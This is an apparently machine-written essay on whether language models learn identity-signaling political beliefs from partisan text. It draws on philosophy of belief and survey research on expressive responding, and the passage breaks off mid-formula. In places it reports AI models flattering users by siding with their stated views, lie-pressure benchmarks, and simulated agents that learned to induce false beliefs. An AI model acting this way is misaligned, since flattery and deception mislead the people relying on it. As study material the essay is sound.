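# Do Language Models Learn Identity-Signaling Beliefs from Partisan Text?

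## What the question asks and the terms it needs

When people make factual claims about politics, they are often reporting what they think is true, but sometimes they are mainly showing which side they are on. An identity-signaling belief is one that a person holds or states largely because it shows membership of a group or loyalty to it. A world-model belief tracks evidence, and its holder uses it to predict, infer and act. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of human writing that contain many beliefs of both kinds, usually without labels to distinguish them.

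Marta, an invented example, manages a warehouse and votes against the president's party at every election. For a year she has found it increasingly hard to fill shifts because applicants already have two other offers. In a thread about the economy on her local forum, she writes that unemployment is rising under this president. The official rate is falling, and she doesn't act at work as if it were rising. Last month she raised starting wages to attract applicants.

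Suppose a model's training text contains a hundred thousand posts like Marta's. The model could learn that unemployment is rising. It could learn that supporters of her party say unemployment is rising when the other party holds the presidency. Or it could learn a more specific pattern, that these supporters say so without relying on it and still set wages as if workers were scarce.

Each of these lessons would affect the model's outputs differently. A model that had learned the claim as a truth would repeat it to anyone who asked and use it to forecast tax revenue. A model that had learned only who makes the claim would give the official figure in reply to a neutral question, but write "rising" when continuing a post by one of Marta's fellow partisans. If asked to continue Marta's story, it might also have her cut wages, because it would treat the claim as something she believes. A model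 that had learned the claim as a signal would have her post it but not act on it. A model could also learn some of each.

Many people in real surveys give answers like Marta's. In April 2023 the US unemployment rate was 3.4%, the same as in May 1969, yet The Guardian (2023) reported that 60% of Republicans, 53% of independents and 40% of Democrats thought it was nearing a 50-year high. The party gap, meaning the difference between the average answers of Democrats and Republicans to the same question, was 20 points, in the direction expected with a Democrat in the White House. We can't tell from this gap how many of the Republicans were signaling. But 40% of Democrats made the same mistake without an obvious partisan motive, which suggests that much of it was due to ignorance.

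### How a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where xᵢ is the next token and x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, describe pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, as repeating this prediction over an enormous corpus. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. No step checks whether a sentence is true. If the text so far reads "Under this president unemployment has", training makes whatever the writers in the corpus put next more probable, whether or not it is accurate.

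Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a forum discussion well means simulating the people in it, including their goals and dispositions, because what people write next depends on who they are. Such a simulated speaker is called a "persona", which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. A model that can infer the persona from the opening lines will predict the rest better, for example by giving "risen" a higher probability after three angry sentences about the president.

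A toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows the mechanism in simplified form. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents, each by a single author whose type was not marked, and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the documents the trained network produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author. The network therefore reproduced the mix of voices rather than settling on one account of the toy world. By the fifth token of a document, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal state identified the author's type 98% of the time. When Andreas set that internal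 state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions in 89% of cases.

This is a clean demonstration that a model can learn who says what from unlabeled text. It doesn't cover Marta's case, though, because Andreas's authors believe whatever they write. To learn that a group says something without relying on it, a model would need text that shows both what its members say and what they do, such as the forum post and the wage decision. It is not obvious how often partisan text shows what they do.

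Pre-training yields a base model, which does little besides continue text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller and more deliberately chosen data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. Preference training follows, using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that raters preferred and one that they rejected, to shift the model toward the preferred kind. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses predicted human preferences as a reward. Marks and colleagues think of the result as one more character, "the Assistant", which fine-tuning selects and refines from the repertoire that the model learned in pre-training. They leave open how complete that account is. If it is roughly right,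 a chatbot that gives the correct unemployment rate as the Assistant may still be able to answer as Marta would.

### Personas, users and confidence

Persona conditioning means making a model answer as a described person, through a prompt, examples or fine-tuning. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gives "You are a 45-year-old White man" as a typical opening for such a prompt. Fine-tuning takes more work, because researchers must train the model on real survey data until it predicts the distribution of a subgroup's answers. A persona-conditioned model that answers survey questions in place of a person is called a simulated respondent. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of simulated Spanish readers of politicians' posts, reports in its review of earlier work that the form of the persona cue changes what the model simulates.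 A finding from one prompt format may therefore depend partly on that format.

If a model conditioned as a supporter of Marta's party answers that unemployment is rising, it may simply be portraying that supporter well. The answer is weak evidence of what the same model would tell a neutral questioner.

In ordinary use, nobody assigns the model a persona, but it may well infer the user's identity. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs. In opinion sycophancy, the model shifts its answer toward a view the user has stated. In identity sycophancy, it shifts its answer toward the view it predicts for someone of the user's identity. Marta could encounter opinion sycophancy after saying that unemployment is rising, and identity sycophancy after mentioning only how she votes.

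Many tests don't separate the two. In one that Yang and colleagues used, a user describes their background and core beliefs, and the model then picks one of two stances on a question in politics, philosophy or language technology. They ran it on three openly documented models at each stage of training. The base models already sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time, and the finished ones 92% to 94%. In two of the three models, most of the rise had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training; in the third, most of it came later. The base models' figure is the most relevant to partisan text, since nobody had yet trained them to please a user. Plausibly, they were continuing a document whose author had just declared a view, and so they stuck to that view.

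Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 70% confidence in each, about seventy of them are correct.

### Facts and opinions

*Fact-opinion differentiation* (2024), a study of how well Americans tell facts from opinions, defines a statement of fact as one that objective evidence can prove or disprove, and a statement of opinion as one that depends on personal values and preferences. "Unemployment rose last year" is a statement of fact and "unemployment is too high" is a statement of opinion, though they sound alike in an argument and may appear in the same paragraph of a model's training text. A statement of fact can be false. Someone who puts the unemployment rate at 10.5% when the official figure is 3.7% has made an error, even if they call the claim an opinion.

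Some statements are borderline. Pollsters at the Pew Research Center once tested the sentence "Voter fraud across the U.S. has undermined the results of our elections". Evidence is relevant to it, but people can disagree about when a result counts as undermined. Marta's sentence needs a specific unemployment rate and start date before anyone can mark it right or wrong.

The people who write the training text also confuse facts with opinions. *Fact-opinion differentiation* analyzes a 2019 survey in which respondents sorted twelve claims into facts and opinions, and nearly half of them (45.7%) did no better than guessing. The more strongly respondents favored one party's politicians over the other's, the more they tended to misclassify their own side's claims as facts and the other side's as opinions. Training text written by such people will contain many value judgments phrased as facts, and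 some false factual claims that the writers would defend as opinions.

The distinction determines what a result about models can show. Suppose a model playing a Republican favors lower taxes. Researchers can check that against what real Republicans say, but there is no record of a correct tax rate, so the question of whether the model learned a falsehood as true does not arise. If the model makes a claim about the unemployment rate, researchers can compare it with both what Republicans say and the recorded rate. Sycophancy also means something different in the two cases. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a model that stops correcting a user's false claim and accepts it from a model that gives up a neutral stance to endorse the user's opinion, where there was no right answer to abandon.

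Much of the evidence on AI concerns opinions. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) finds that most sycophancy research uses subjective or opinion-laden questions and that factual ones remain underexplored. Researchers who do test facts often choose topics far from politics. Yang and colleagues, for example, use mathematics and medical questions for their factual test, while their political items ask for a stance. Marta's sentence is a checkable claim associated with a party, so neither kind of evidence covers it directly. Either kind can still bear on it, but only if we assume that models handle partisan facts the way they handle partisan opinions, or the way they handle nonpolitical facts such as arithmetic.

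### What "belief" means when the subject is a model

Marta's case depends on the difference between saying something and relying on it, so finding the same difference in a model requires a test of reliance. Researchers can gather three kinds of evidence without deciding whether a model literally believes anything.

Stable answers are the easiest to collect. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a condition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text that fits P, when asked directly about P. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turn a similar idea into a procedure for checkable claims, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask the model the question three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" when the replies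 conflict. They then compare the belief with what the model states under pressure to lie. The procedure thus separates what a model states from what it believes, as Marta's post requires. But a model could also give a stable answer because it has memorized a slogan.

A stricter test is whether the model uses the claim in further reasoning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a model, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave it tasks that never mention the fact, such as writing code to run a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. They also argued with the model to see whether it would back down.

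The remaining evidence comes from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a truth probe, on these activations to separate true statements from false ones. If the activations for a planted claim resemble those for claims the model learned as true, that is one reason to call the planted claim a belief.

These tests can disagree, so relying on only one can mislead. When Slocum and colleagues planted a fact by prompt alone, the model applied it in the indirect tasks but often dropped it when challenged, and the claim could still be distinguished from genuine knowledge in the model's activations. Further training on tens of thousands of synthetic documents written as if the fact were true worked much better on all of these tests, except when the fact was absurd. One model trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse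 cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that asserted it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts its behavior. They also explain that this prediction is hard to check because a change of prompt may alter what the model believes, make it role-play or lead it to mislead, and these look much the same from outside. Persona conditioning is one such change of prompt. A model that only converses also has no firm line between acting and talking. We can look at Marta's payroll, but a chatbot asked what it would pay new staff just produces more text. Models that run code or operate other software provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say.

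Philosophers have also questioned whether language models have beliefs at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a system can carry information without believing it, since a belief is a state that is correct only if true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief, and allows that models may contain nothing that meets them. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warns that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are.

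Andreas raises a different concern, which applies most directly to partisan text. If people with incompatible beliefs wrote the corpus, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold any belief about a given claim. On this view, beliefs belong to the speakers the model simulates, so we can't say whether it thinks unemployment is rising without specifying the speaker. Slocum and colleagues' finding that planted facts survived argument is compatible with this view, because they were questioning an assistant, and the model could hold a firm belief as that character and a different belief as another.

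## How a belief can serve as a sign of group membership

Marta's post about unemployment goes out to people she votes with, and she cares what they think of her. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser has built a theory of belief around situations like this. In *Thoughts for Sale* (2022), on a Cardiff University blog, Funkhouser gives the argument in plain terms:

1. Other people detect our beliefs from what we say, how we behave and how our faces look.
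2. They treat us differently depending on the beliefs they detect, for instance when they choose whom to befriend or hire.
3. This treatment puts selection pressure on beliefs. People tend to acquire and keep the ones that bring social benefits, through inborn tendencies, imitation or learning, whether or not those beliefs are true.
4. Some beliefs therefore persist because of what they tell others about the believer, and these beliefs are signals.

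The last step depends on what counts as a signal. Funkhouser (2021), in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, defines a signal as something that design or selection has shaped to communicate information, so that a receiver detects it and changes its behavior. A visitor can infer from Marta's muddy boots that she has been out in the yard, but she doesn't wear the mud to inform anyone, so biologists would call it a cue. Her high-visibility vest is a signal because its makers designed it to be seen. Marta's belief can be a signal even if she doesn't intend it as one, and Funkhouser thinks people are mostly unaware of their motives for signaling.

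Funkhouser acknowledges that few of the beliefs others can detect become signals. For example, nobody's standing depends on their view of the best route home. A belief must also signal group membership better than the alternatives, such as wearing a red hat or lying. People know that anyone can put on a hat or say a sentence, so real conviction may be more persuasive. In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, the philosopher Dan Williams adds that liars have to keep track of their lies, while a false political belief rarely harms the believer because one person's view hardly ever changes a policy.

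Marta is an exception because if she believed that jobs were scarce, she would offer too little pay and lose applicants. On this account, she does better to say that jobs are scarce without believing it, while a retired friend could believe it without losing anything.

According to Funkhouser, a belief can become a signal in four ways. People may display more prominently a belief they already hold, exaggerate it, or adopt a new one purely for its social effect. The set of believers may also change until most of the remaining believers want to send the signal. Exaggerating a belief or adopting a new one pulls beliefs away from the evidence, but the other two ways don't change a belief's content, so an accurate belief can also become a signal.

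### Why an odd claim marks a group better than an obvious truth

How much a claim tells a listener about the speaker depends on how much more common it is inside the group than outside. Suppose the listener starts with even odds that a stranger belongs to the group. After hearing the claim, the probability of membership is

p_in / (p_in + p_out),

where p_in is the share of members who would make the claim and p_out is the share of outsiders who would. For "grass is green" the two shares are equal and the answer stays at 50%. For the unemployment claim in the April 2023 poll the shares were 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats, so hearing it would raise the probability that the speaker was a Republican rather than a Democrat only to 60%, even if everyone who believed it said so. A claim that 30% of one party and 1% of the other would make raises it to about 97%, even though most members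 never make it.

Van Leeuwen explains in *The Trinity and the Light Switch* why true beliefs tend to be poor signs of group membership. If one group correctly believes that there is a river beyond the hill, outsiders will believe it too once they cross the hill, and the belief will no longer distinguish the group. Falsehoods don't spread to outsiders in this way. A true belief can still stay distinctive for a while, especially if the other group is committed to denying it.

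The social penalty for holding a belief may matter as well as its rarity. Williams (2022), in *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, proposes that groups embrace beliefs outsiders find absurd because holding them shows commitment. Someone who professes such a belief loses standing with outsiders, which makes it harder to leave the group. Signals that are easy to send are weaker evidence. *The application of Signalling Theory to health-related trust problems*, which concerns herbal clinics in Ghana and Tanzania, gives smiling as an example of a signal that honest and dishonest people can send equally easily.

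Marta's claim is a weak signal on both counts, because many people outside her party make the same mistake and nobody will shun her for it. Others might take it as routine support for her party, but it would hardly convince anyone who doubted her loyalty.

### What may be going on in the speaker's head

Funkhouser thinks the speaker really believes the claim. Social rewards explain why she has the belief, but once she has it, it can guide her vote and other choices. This account fits Marta poorly. Levy (2024) points out in *Believing in Shmeliefs* that a theory that treats signals as genuine beliefs predicts that people will resist contrary evidence, but it doesn't predict that they will fail to act on what they profess.

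Levy's *Showing our seams* (2018), a reply to Funkhouser, accepts that some beliefs signal to others but argues that the theory leaves out beliefs that are signals to oneself. Marta's claim, for example, might reassure her that she is a loyal supporter even if nobody read it. The paper argues that the theory also leaves out signals that fall short of full belief. Levy later describes one such state, the "shmelief", which begins as playful imagining and absorbs the person until they mistake it for a belief. Levy thinks shmeliefs are rarer than other advocates of the idea suppose, because many bizarre reports are insincere and many others are genuine beliefs.

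Van Leeuwen distinguishes more sharply between two attitudes that are both called "belief". A mundane belief guides actions that fail if it is false. If you are wrong about which switch turns on the light, you start the garbage disposal instead and soon correct the belief. A groupish belief helps make you a member of a group. You can adopt it more or less by choice, it survives contrary evidence, and it mostly leads you to profess it. For example, people who perform rain dances still dig irrigation ditches. On this view, Marta groupishly believes that unemployment is rising and mundanely believes that workers are scarce, and only the mundane belief affects her payroll.

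Hannon, in *Disagreement or Badmouthing?*, goes further and treats much political disagreement as cheering and booing. A partisan who makes a factual claim may know it is false, or may have no stable view. Hannon is willing to call some of these states "fragile beliefs" but thinks they are too flimsy to count as the convictions that democratic theory assumes voters have. Hannon concedes that the comparison with sports is limited, since fans usually know they are just cheering and partisans may not.

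Westra (2023), in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, asks instead how other people interpret such speakers, and takes no position on the speakers' actual mental states. Westra argues that we use an epistemic concept of belief to track what people take to be true, and a symbolic concept to track their identity and their obligations to their group. Under the epistemic concept, if we think Sally believes her marble is in the basket but she looks in the box, we conclude that we were wrong about her belief. George, a real supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory, told a television interviewer during Joe Biden's presidency that Donald Trump was still president. Westra expects that George's fellow believers would have accused him of disloyalty if he had backed down. Outsiders often miss the symbolic reading and tend to conclude that people like George are ignorant or irrational.

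Experiments suggest that people draw this distinction. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) reports three studies with 1,843 US adults. Participants treated beliefs that serve to track the truth differently from beliefs with other functions, such as social signaling, even when the content and the believer's certainty were the same. For example, they preferred "believe" over "think" when describing beliefs that don't mainly track truth. These results are direct evidence of how people attribute beliefs, but only indirect evidence about the beliefs themselves. A language model could in principle learn from the choice of verb, although Marta's post contains neither word.

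### Four tests

These accounts disagree about the speaker's mind, but between them they suggest four things to look for in an identity-signaling belief:

1. The audience test: the claim changes with who is listening, or with what a wrong answer costs.
2. The use test: the speaker makes little use of the claim in inference and action.
3. The evidence test: the claim survives evidence that ought to change it.
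4. The group test: the claim follows group membership more closely than it follows evidence.

The audience test follows from the definition of a signal. If people make a claim for its effect on an audience, they should make it less strongly when the audience leaves or when they are rewarded for accuracy. Researchers use a version of this test when they pay survey respondents for correct answers. The test should detect people who are pretending, but Funkhouser expects that many people come to believe the signal fully, and the test will miss them because they will say the same thing in private.

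Westra recounts that George said Trump was running the military but, when asked in the same interview, denied that Trump was therefore to blame for what had happened in Afghanistan. Westra's other example is Pizzagate, the theory that Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. Millions of people reportedly believed it, yet only one went there with a rifle to free the children, while others left the restaurant bad reviews. Hannon cites a survey of about 500 Americans in which over 25% of liberals, but only 6% of conservatives, agreed both that President Obama's policies had already created a strong economic revival and that Republican laws had made a strong recovery impossible. Anyone who reasoned from either statement would probably notice that the two contradict each other.

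Inaction is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Pizzagate's believers may have stayed home because they were unsure or afraid, and ordinary people can't act on most political claims. The use test works best on claims like Marta's, which affect a decision she has to make anyway.

The evidence test is based on Van Leeuwen's point that loyalty would be questionable if a piece of evidence could end it. But people also dismiss evidence for good reasons, for instance when its source has misled them before.

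In an experiment that Hannon describes, Geoffrey Cohen told Democrats and Republicans about two welfare programs, one very stingy and one very generous. Each side approved of whichever program Cohen said its own party supported, and the participants insisted that they were judging on the merits. Cohen's experiment dealt with policy opinions. To apply the same group test to a factual claim, researchers can check whether people who have seen the same figures still divide by party, and whether they switch sides when the presidency changes hands. For example, if Marta announces that unemployment is falling in the month her party takes office, before any new figures have come out, she is following the party.

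None of these tests is enough alone. In the Hear This Idea interview, Williams says of a similar list that no single feature is diagnostic, but several together make a strong case.

### Two hard cases

"Joe Biden won the 2020 election" is a true statement that can also signal group membership. Westra notes that who won more votes used to be a simple matter of fact, but that after 2020 the claim that Trump had won became a loyalty test among Republicans, who ostracized public figures for disavowing it. A Democrat might often say that Biden won, and say it more among friends, even though no payment for accuracy would change her answer. She would have relied on the belief during his term, when she expected him to appoint judges, and she would cite the certified counts if asked why she holds it. The group test can't show whether her belief follows her party or the evidence, because both support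 the same answer. She seems to have a world-model belief that she also displays as a signal.

A true belief can still be an identity-signaling one. A Democrat might state a true election result purely out of loyalty, and would have denied the result had it gone the other way. Vesga and colleagues give the example of two invented people who both believe that a Republican will win the next election, Jane because of her research and Jack because of his political identity. While the evidence favors the claim, Jane and Jack may be hard to tell apart. We would learn more by watching what each does when the evidence turns against it, or by asking how they reacted to an election that their side lost.

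The other hard case is a sincere mistake. Tom, Marta's retired cousin, also says that unemployment is rising. He heard it from friends who have given him sound advice for thirty years, and who also told him that the government manipulates its figures. He says the same thing to everyone, would bet money on it, and has urged his grandson not to quit a job before finding another. Tom therefore looks like an ordinary believer on the audience and use tests. But he dismisses the official rate, and since all his friends vote the same way, his belief follows his group. The evidence and group tests would therefore wrongly count him as signaling.

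### Trust as a rival explanation

If many people are like Tom, much of what looks like signaling may just be trust in one's own side. Levy argues that people can rationally hold beliefs that others find bizarre if sources they regard as authoritative vouch for those beliefs, particularly if the sources have also undercut conflicting testimony in advance. For example, someone who thinks that COVID vaccines are riskier than the disease can cite a minority of real physicians and scientists. When two parties trust different experts, their beliefs will differ and resist evidence even if no one is signaling. Levy also warns that motivated reasoning is very difficult to separate from rational updating in experiments, because we can often explain a stubborn belief by attributing to the believer assumptions that make it reasonable.

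This seems to me the strongest objection to reading partisan falsehoods as signals, but Levy accepts that trust doesn't explain everything. No plausible expert vouches for the claim that vaccines contain microchips which 5G networks will activate, and a subculture's trust in that claim can't explain why its members adopted it. Trust also doesn't explain Marta's behavior. If her friends had simply misinformed her, she would have set wages according to what they told her.

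The two explanations also make different predictions about who believes most firmly. In the Hear This Idea interview, Williams suggests, without offering data, that signaling beliefs should be most prominent among people with the greatest incentive to prove their loyalty, such as those with low status in the group. If trust alone explained these beliefs, they should be most prominent among the people who hear most from the trusted sources. Researchers could also separate the explanations by changing the rewards for holding a belief and leaving the information alone. If a group stopped caring whether its members held the belief, signaling predicts that it would fade, while trust predicts that it would last as long as the sources kept repeating it. Both tests are proposals for research.

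A related objection is that voters follow their party's position as a shortcut, because they know the party shares their general outlook. Hannon replies that the political scientist Gabriel Lenz tested this idea and found little support for it. But the objection concerns policy positions, and people might still rely on their party for facts.

Loyalty can also shape a belief by affecting whom people trust, as when they dismiss a report because the person who brought it belongs to the wrong team. Even then, Tom's belief would not be identity-signaling, because he holds it on his friends' word and would hold it if nobody ever found out. For everyday errors about something like the unemployment rate, ignorance and trust seem the better default explanations. A party gap and stubbornness shouldn't overturn that default without some support from the audience or use test.

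### Copying a signal without signaling

Funkhouser extends the theory to machines. If others detect and respond to an artificial system's belief-like states, design or learning can reshape those states because of the response. A self-driving car might adjust its internal picture of the road because other cars can read that picture. A blockchain is a public ledger that exists partly to be seen and trusted. Bitcoin's costly computation makes its ledger credible.

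Signaling doesn't require biology. *Explaining costly religious practices* says that any signaling explanation needs payoffs for senders and receivers, and strategies that shift toward better payoffs. Software can have both. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* describes simulated agents that plan for reward while modeling what an observer will infer from their actions. The agents learned to hide information and induce false beliefs, although the researchers had not written manipulation into the agents' goals.

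Pre-training on partisan text does not reward a model for what readers conclude about its loyalties. The model would learn the same thing from Marta's sentence whether her friends had cheered the post or ignored it. Approval may have shaped what Marta writes, and the model learns the resulting pattern, but it copies the signal without acquiring its function. Its output can still be informative, as the mud on Marta's boots is. If it completes a post with "rising", we may infer that the opening sounded partisan.

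Preference training comes closer, because raters respond to a model's answers and their responses change what the model says next, so receivers help select the answers. But the model would be signaling group membership only if raters rewarded answers for showing that it was on their side, and raters may instead enjoy agreement or think the answer correct. Selection by raters also can't explain all apparent siding with the user, since the base models that Yang and colleagues tested already showed it.

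The four tests therefore have to be interpreted differently for a model. If a person's claim varies with the audience, that is some evidence of a social motive. But a model doesn't vote and has no friends to lose, so the same variation may show only that its training text varied in the same way.

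## How much of what partisans tell surveys is expressive

Expressive responding means giving survey answers that are more partisan than one's underlying perceptions. Researchers measure it by running the audience test as an experiment. They change what people gain from a partisan answer and see whether the party gap shrinks.

### Two routes to a partisan answer

Suppose an interviewer phones Marta and asks whether unemployment has gone up or down under this president. Her experience of hiring suggests it has gone down, but she could still answer "up" for either of two reasons.

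One is partisan cheerleading. Marta thinks the rate has probably fallen but deliberately says the opposite, because she wants the poll to reflect badly on the president or just enjoys saying it. The other is congenial inference, which involves no intent to misreport. Few people have a ready answer to such a question, so they build one from whatever comes to mind. Marta might start from the thought that this president is doing a bad job, remember a neighbor who was out of work last winter, and settle on "up" before she thinks of her unfilled shifts.

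Graham (2026), in *Partisan Expressive Responding*, explains why it matters whether Marta was cheerleading or making a congenial inference. If she was cheerleading, the poll misstates her belief, and she may still use her real belief when she judges the president. If she made a congenial inference, she may reason the same way when she votes, and her biased answer would then be a fair guide to how she would judge him there. In both cases, the survey exaggerates how much party loyalty has distorted the information in her memory.

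Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, count an answer as expressive only if it is also insincere, meaning that the respondent privately believes something else or privately knows that they don't know. This narrower definition partly explains why they are more skeptical than other researchers about how common expressive responding is.

### What payment can reveal

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, began with a model of what money should do to a partisan's answer. A respondent chooses between two answers, one of which flatters her party. Let p be the probability she gives to the flattering answer, I the reward for being correct, and c the pleasure she takes in cheering for her side, with I and c measured against the value she places on honesty. The flattering answer is worth (1 + I)p + c to her, and the other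 answer is worth (1 + I)(1 − p). She gives the flattering one whenever

c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

Suppose Marta thinks there is a 20% chance that unemployment is rising. Without payment, she says "rising" if c is at least 0.6. A reward of I = 1 doubles that threshold to 1.2, so some people who would have cheered without payment now give the answer they think is true. If she were 80% sure that unemployment was rising, the threshold would be negative, and no reward would change her answer because she believes it. If she had no idea, with p at 50%, the threshold would be zero whatever the reward. Both answers would be equally likely to earn the reward, so paying for correct answers couldn't stop her from cheering.

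That last case led Bullock and colleagues to pay some respondents for admitting ignorance as well. In their first experiment, they offered entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for correct answers. On the questions that divided the parties, the gap fell from 11.8% of the answer scale to 5.3%. In the second experiment, it fell from 14.5% to 5.8% when they paid only for correct answers, and to 2.8% when they also paid for "don't know". They concluded that party differences in factual belief "may be more illusory than real".

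Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna had begun similar experiments in 2004, with questions about economic conditions. They measured bias as the percentage of errors that favored the respondent's party minus the percentage that went against it. According to Malka and Adelman, payment reduced bias from 12.9% to 8.1% in their first study, which was barely significant even by a lenient standard. Their second study also tested a plain appeal to be accurate. Bias fell from 9.9% to 3.8% with payment and to 3.4% with the appeal, so the appeal worked as well as payment. But neither had any effect when the question referred to economic conditions under President George W. Bush.

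These experiments established that some party gaps shrink when respondents are paid for correct answers. They provide much less evidence about why, because two different explanations both predict a smaller gap. Payment might lead partisans who were cheering for their side to say what they believe, or it might lead people to think for longer, so that Marta remembers her unfilled shifts before answering.

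The "don't know" results are even harder to interpret. Nearly half of the respondents who could earn money for "don't know" chose it, and Bullock and colleagues placed those answers at the middle of the scale, where they can't add to a party gap. Some of these respondents may have been cheerleaders who knew they were ignorant. Others may have had an honest guess, based on which party they trust with the economy, but took the certain payment. Malka and Adelman point out that the second group would shrink the gap without having been insincere. They add that, in supplementary analyses, paying for correct answers didn't make the answers more accurate. That result is more consistent with respondents being unsure to begin with than with partisans knowing the truth and concealing it.

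Payment also brings problems unrelated to either account. Respondents may look up the answer, which tends to make both parties more accurate, so the effects partly cancel when the parties are compared. Respondents may also give the answer they think the researcher considers correct. A person who distrusts official statistics can report the official unemployment rate for a dollar and still not believe it. Graham recommends wording that makes clear what counts as correct, such as naming the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the US unemployment rate. Another solution is to pay for predictions, since respondents can't look up the answers in advance.

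A few studies were designed to separate cheerleading from congenial inference. Khanna and Sood told respondents about the reward only after they had read the question, so any biased reasoning could already have happened and the money would mainly discourage misreporting. This works for only one question per survey, because after that respondents expect to be paid. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let respondents choose which sources to consult before answering. Payment narrowed the gaps without changing which sources people chose, which makes cheerleading somewhat more likely. Congenial inference remains possible, though, because people can also reason in a biased way about balanced sources.

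### Techniques that don't depend on money

The cheapest alternative to payment is to ask people to answer honestly or accurately. A request gives them no reason to search for the answer and little reason to guess what the researcher thinks. Like payment, it has an ambiguous effect, because people who take it seriously may either stop pretending or think harder. It may also be too weak to change answers. Adam Berinsky tried non-financial ways of encouraging sincerity on questions about whether the US government was involved in the September 11 attacks and about Barack Obama's religion, and they did not change the share of respondents who gave the false answer that suited their party.

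Other researchers suspect that respondents are answering a different question from the one asked. A diner who hated the food may rate the service as terrible if the form asks only about service, so researchers can ask about the food as well. In politics, they ask the "unasked question", for example by letting people say whether they agree with a statement before asking whether it is a fact or an opinion. Graham reports that partisans then became less likely to label opinions they shared as facts. Because respondents still have the same motives when they reason about the original question, a smaller gap points to misreporting rather than congenial inference. The risk is that the extra question brings new considerations to mind or clarifies the original one. The researcher must also guess correctly what respondents want to say. When Omer Yair and Gregory Huber asked people to rate the attractiveness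 of others whose politics they knew, a chance to express their partisanship halved the bias among Democrats, but Republicans had shown no such bias.

A list experiment hides each person's answer. One random group sees a list of statements and reports only how many they agree with. Another group sees the same list plus the statement of interest. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about 40% of people agree with the added statement. This method removes the pressure to give an answer the interviewer would approve of. It does little to reduce the private pleasure of siding with one's party, and it has no obvious effect on congenial inference. Researchers have to choose the other statements carefully, because statements similar to the one of interest can prompt new thoughts, and very different ones give away the purpose. If someone agrees with every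 statement or none, their answer is no longer hidden.

Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks avoided these difficulties by finding a claim that almost nobody could believe. They showed respondents unlabeled photographs of the crowds at Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which picture contained more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger. About 15% of Republicans chose the smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. Carelessness can't easily explain a gap of 11 points between the parties, and congenial inference can't explain it either, because respondents only had to look. This is among the best evidence that some partisans knowingly give false answers. It also shows that about 85% of Republicans did not, even though a false answer had no consequences for them. The method only works for claims so implausible that researchers can assume nobody sincerely holds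 them. It would be hard to use for a question about the unemployment rate, which respondents can't check by looking at a photograph.

External validation compares survey answers with records. After mail-in voting became a partisan issue in 2020, Enrijeta Shino, Daniel Smith and Laura Uribe asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. A sizable share of Republicans who usually voted by mail said they usually voted in person. Some might have forgotten and guessed based on what a Republican would be expected to do, a form of congenial inference. To reduce that possibility, Graham reanalyzed only people who had voted the same way in all four elections on record. Misreporting then seems the most likely explanation, but external validation only works for recorded behavior.

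### The average across 44 studies

Graham collected the raw data from 25 articles and preprints and reanalyzed all of it in the same way. The collection covers 44 US studies, 242 questions and about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. Graham coded every answer from 0, the most Democratic option, to 1, the most Republican, and within each study estimated

Y = β₀ + β₁R + β₂T + β₃(R × T) + ε.

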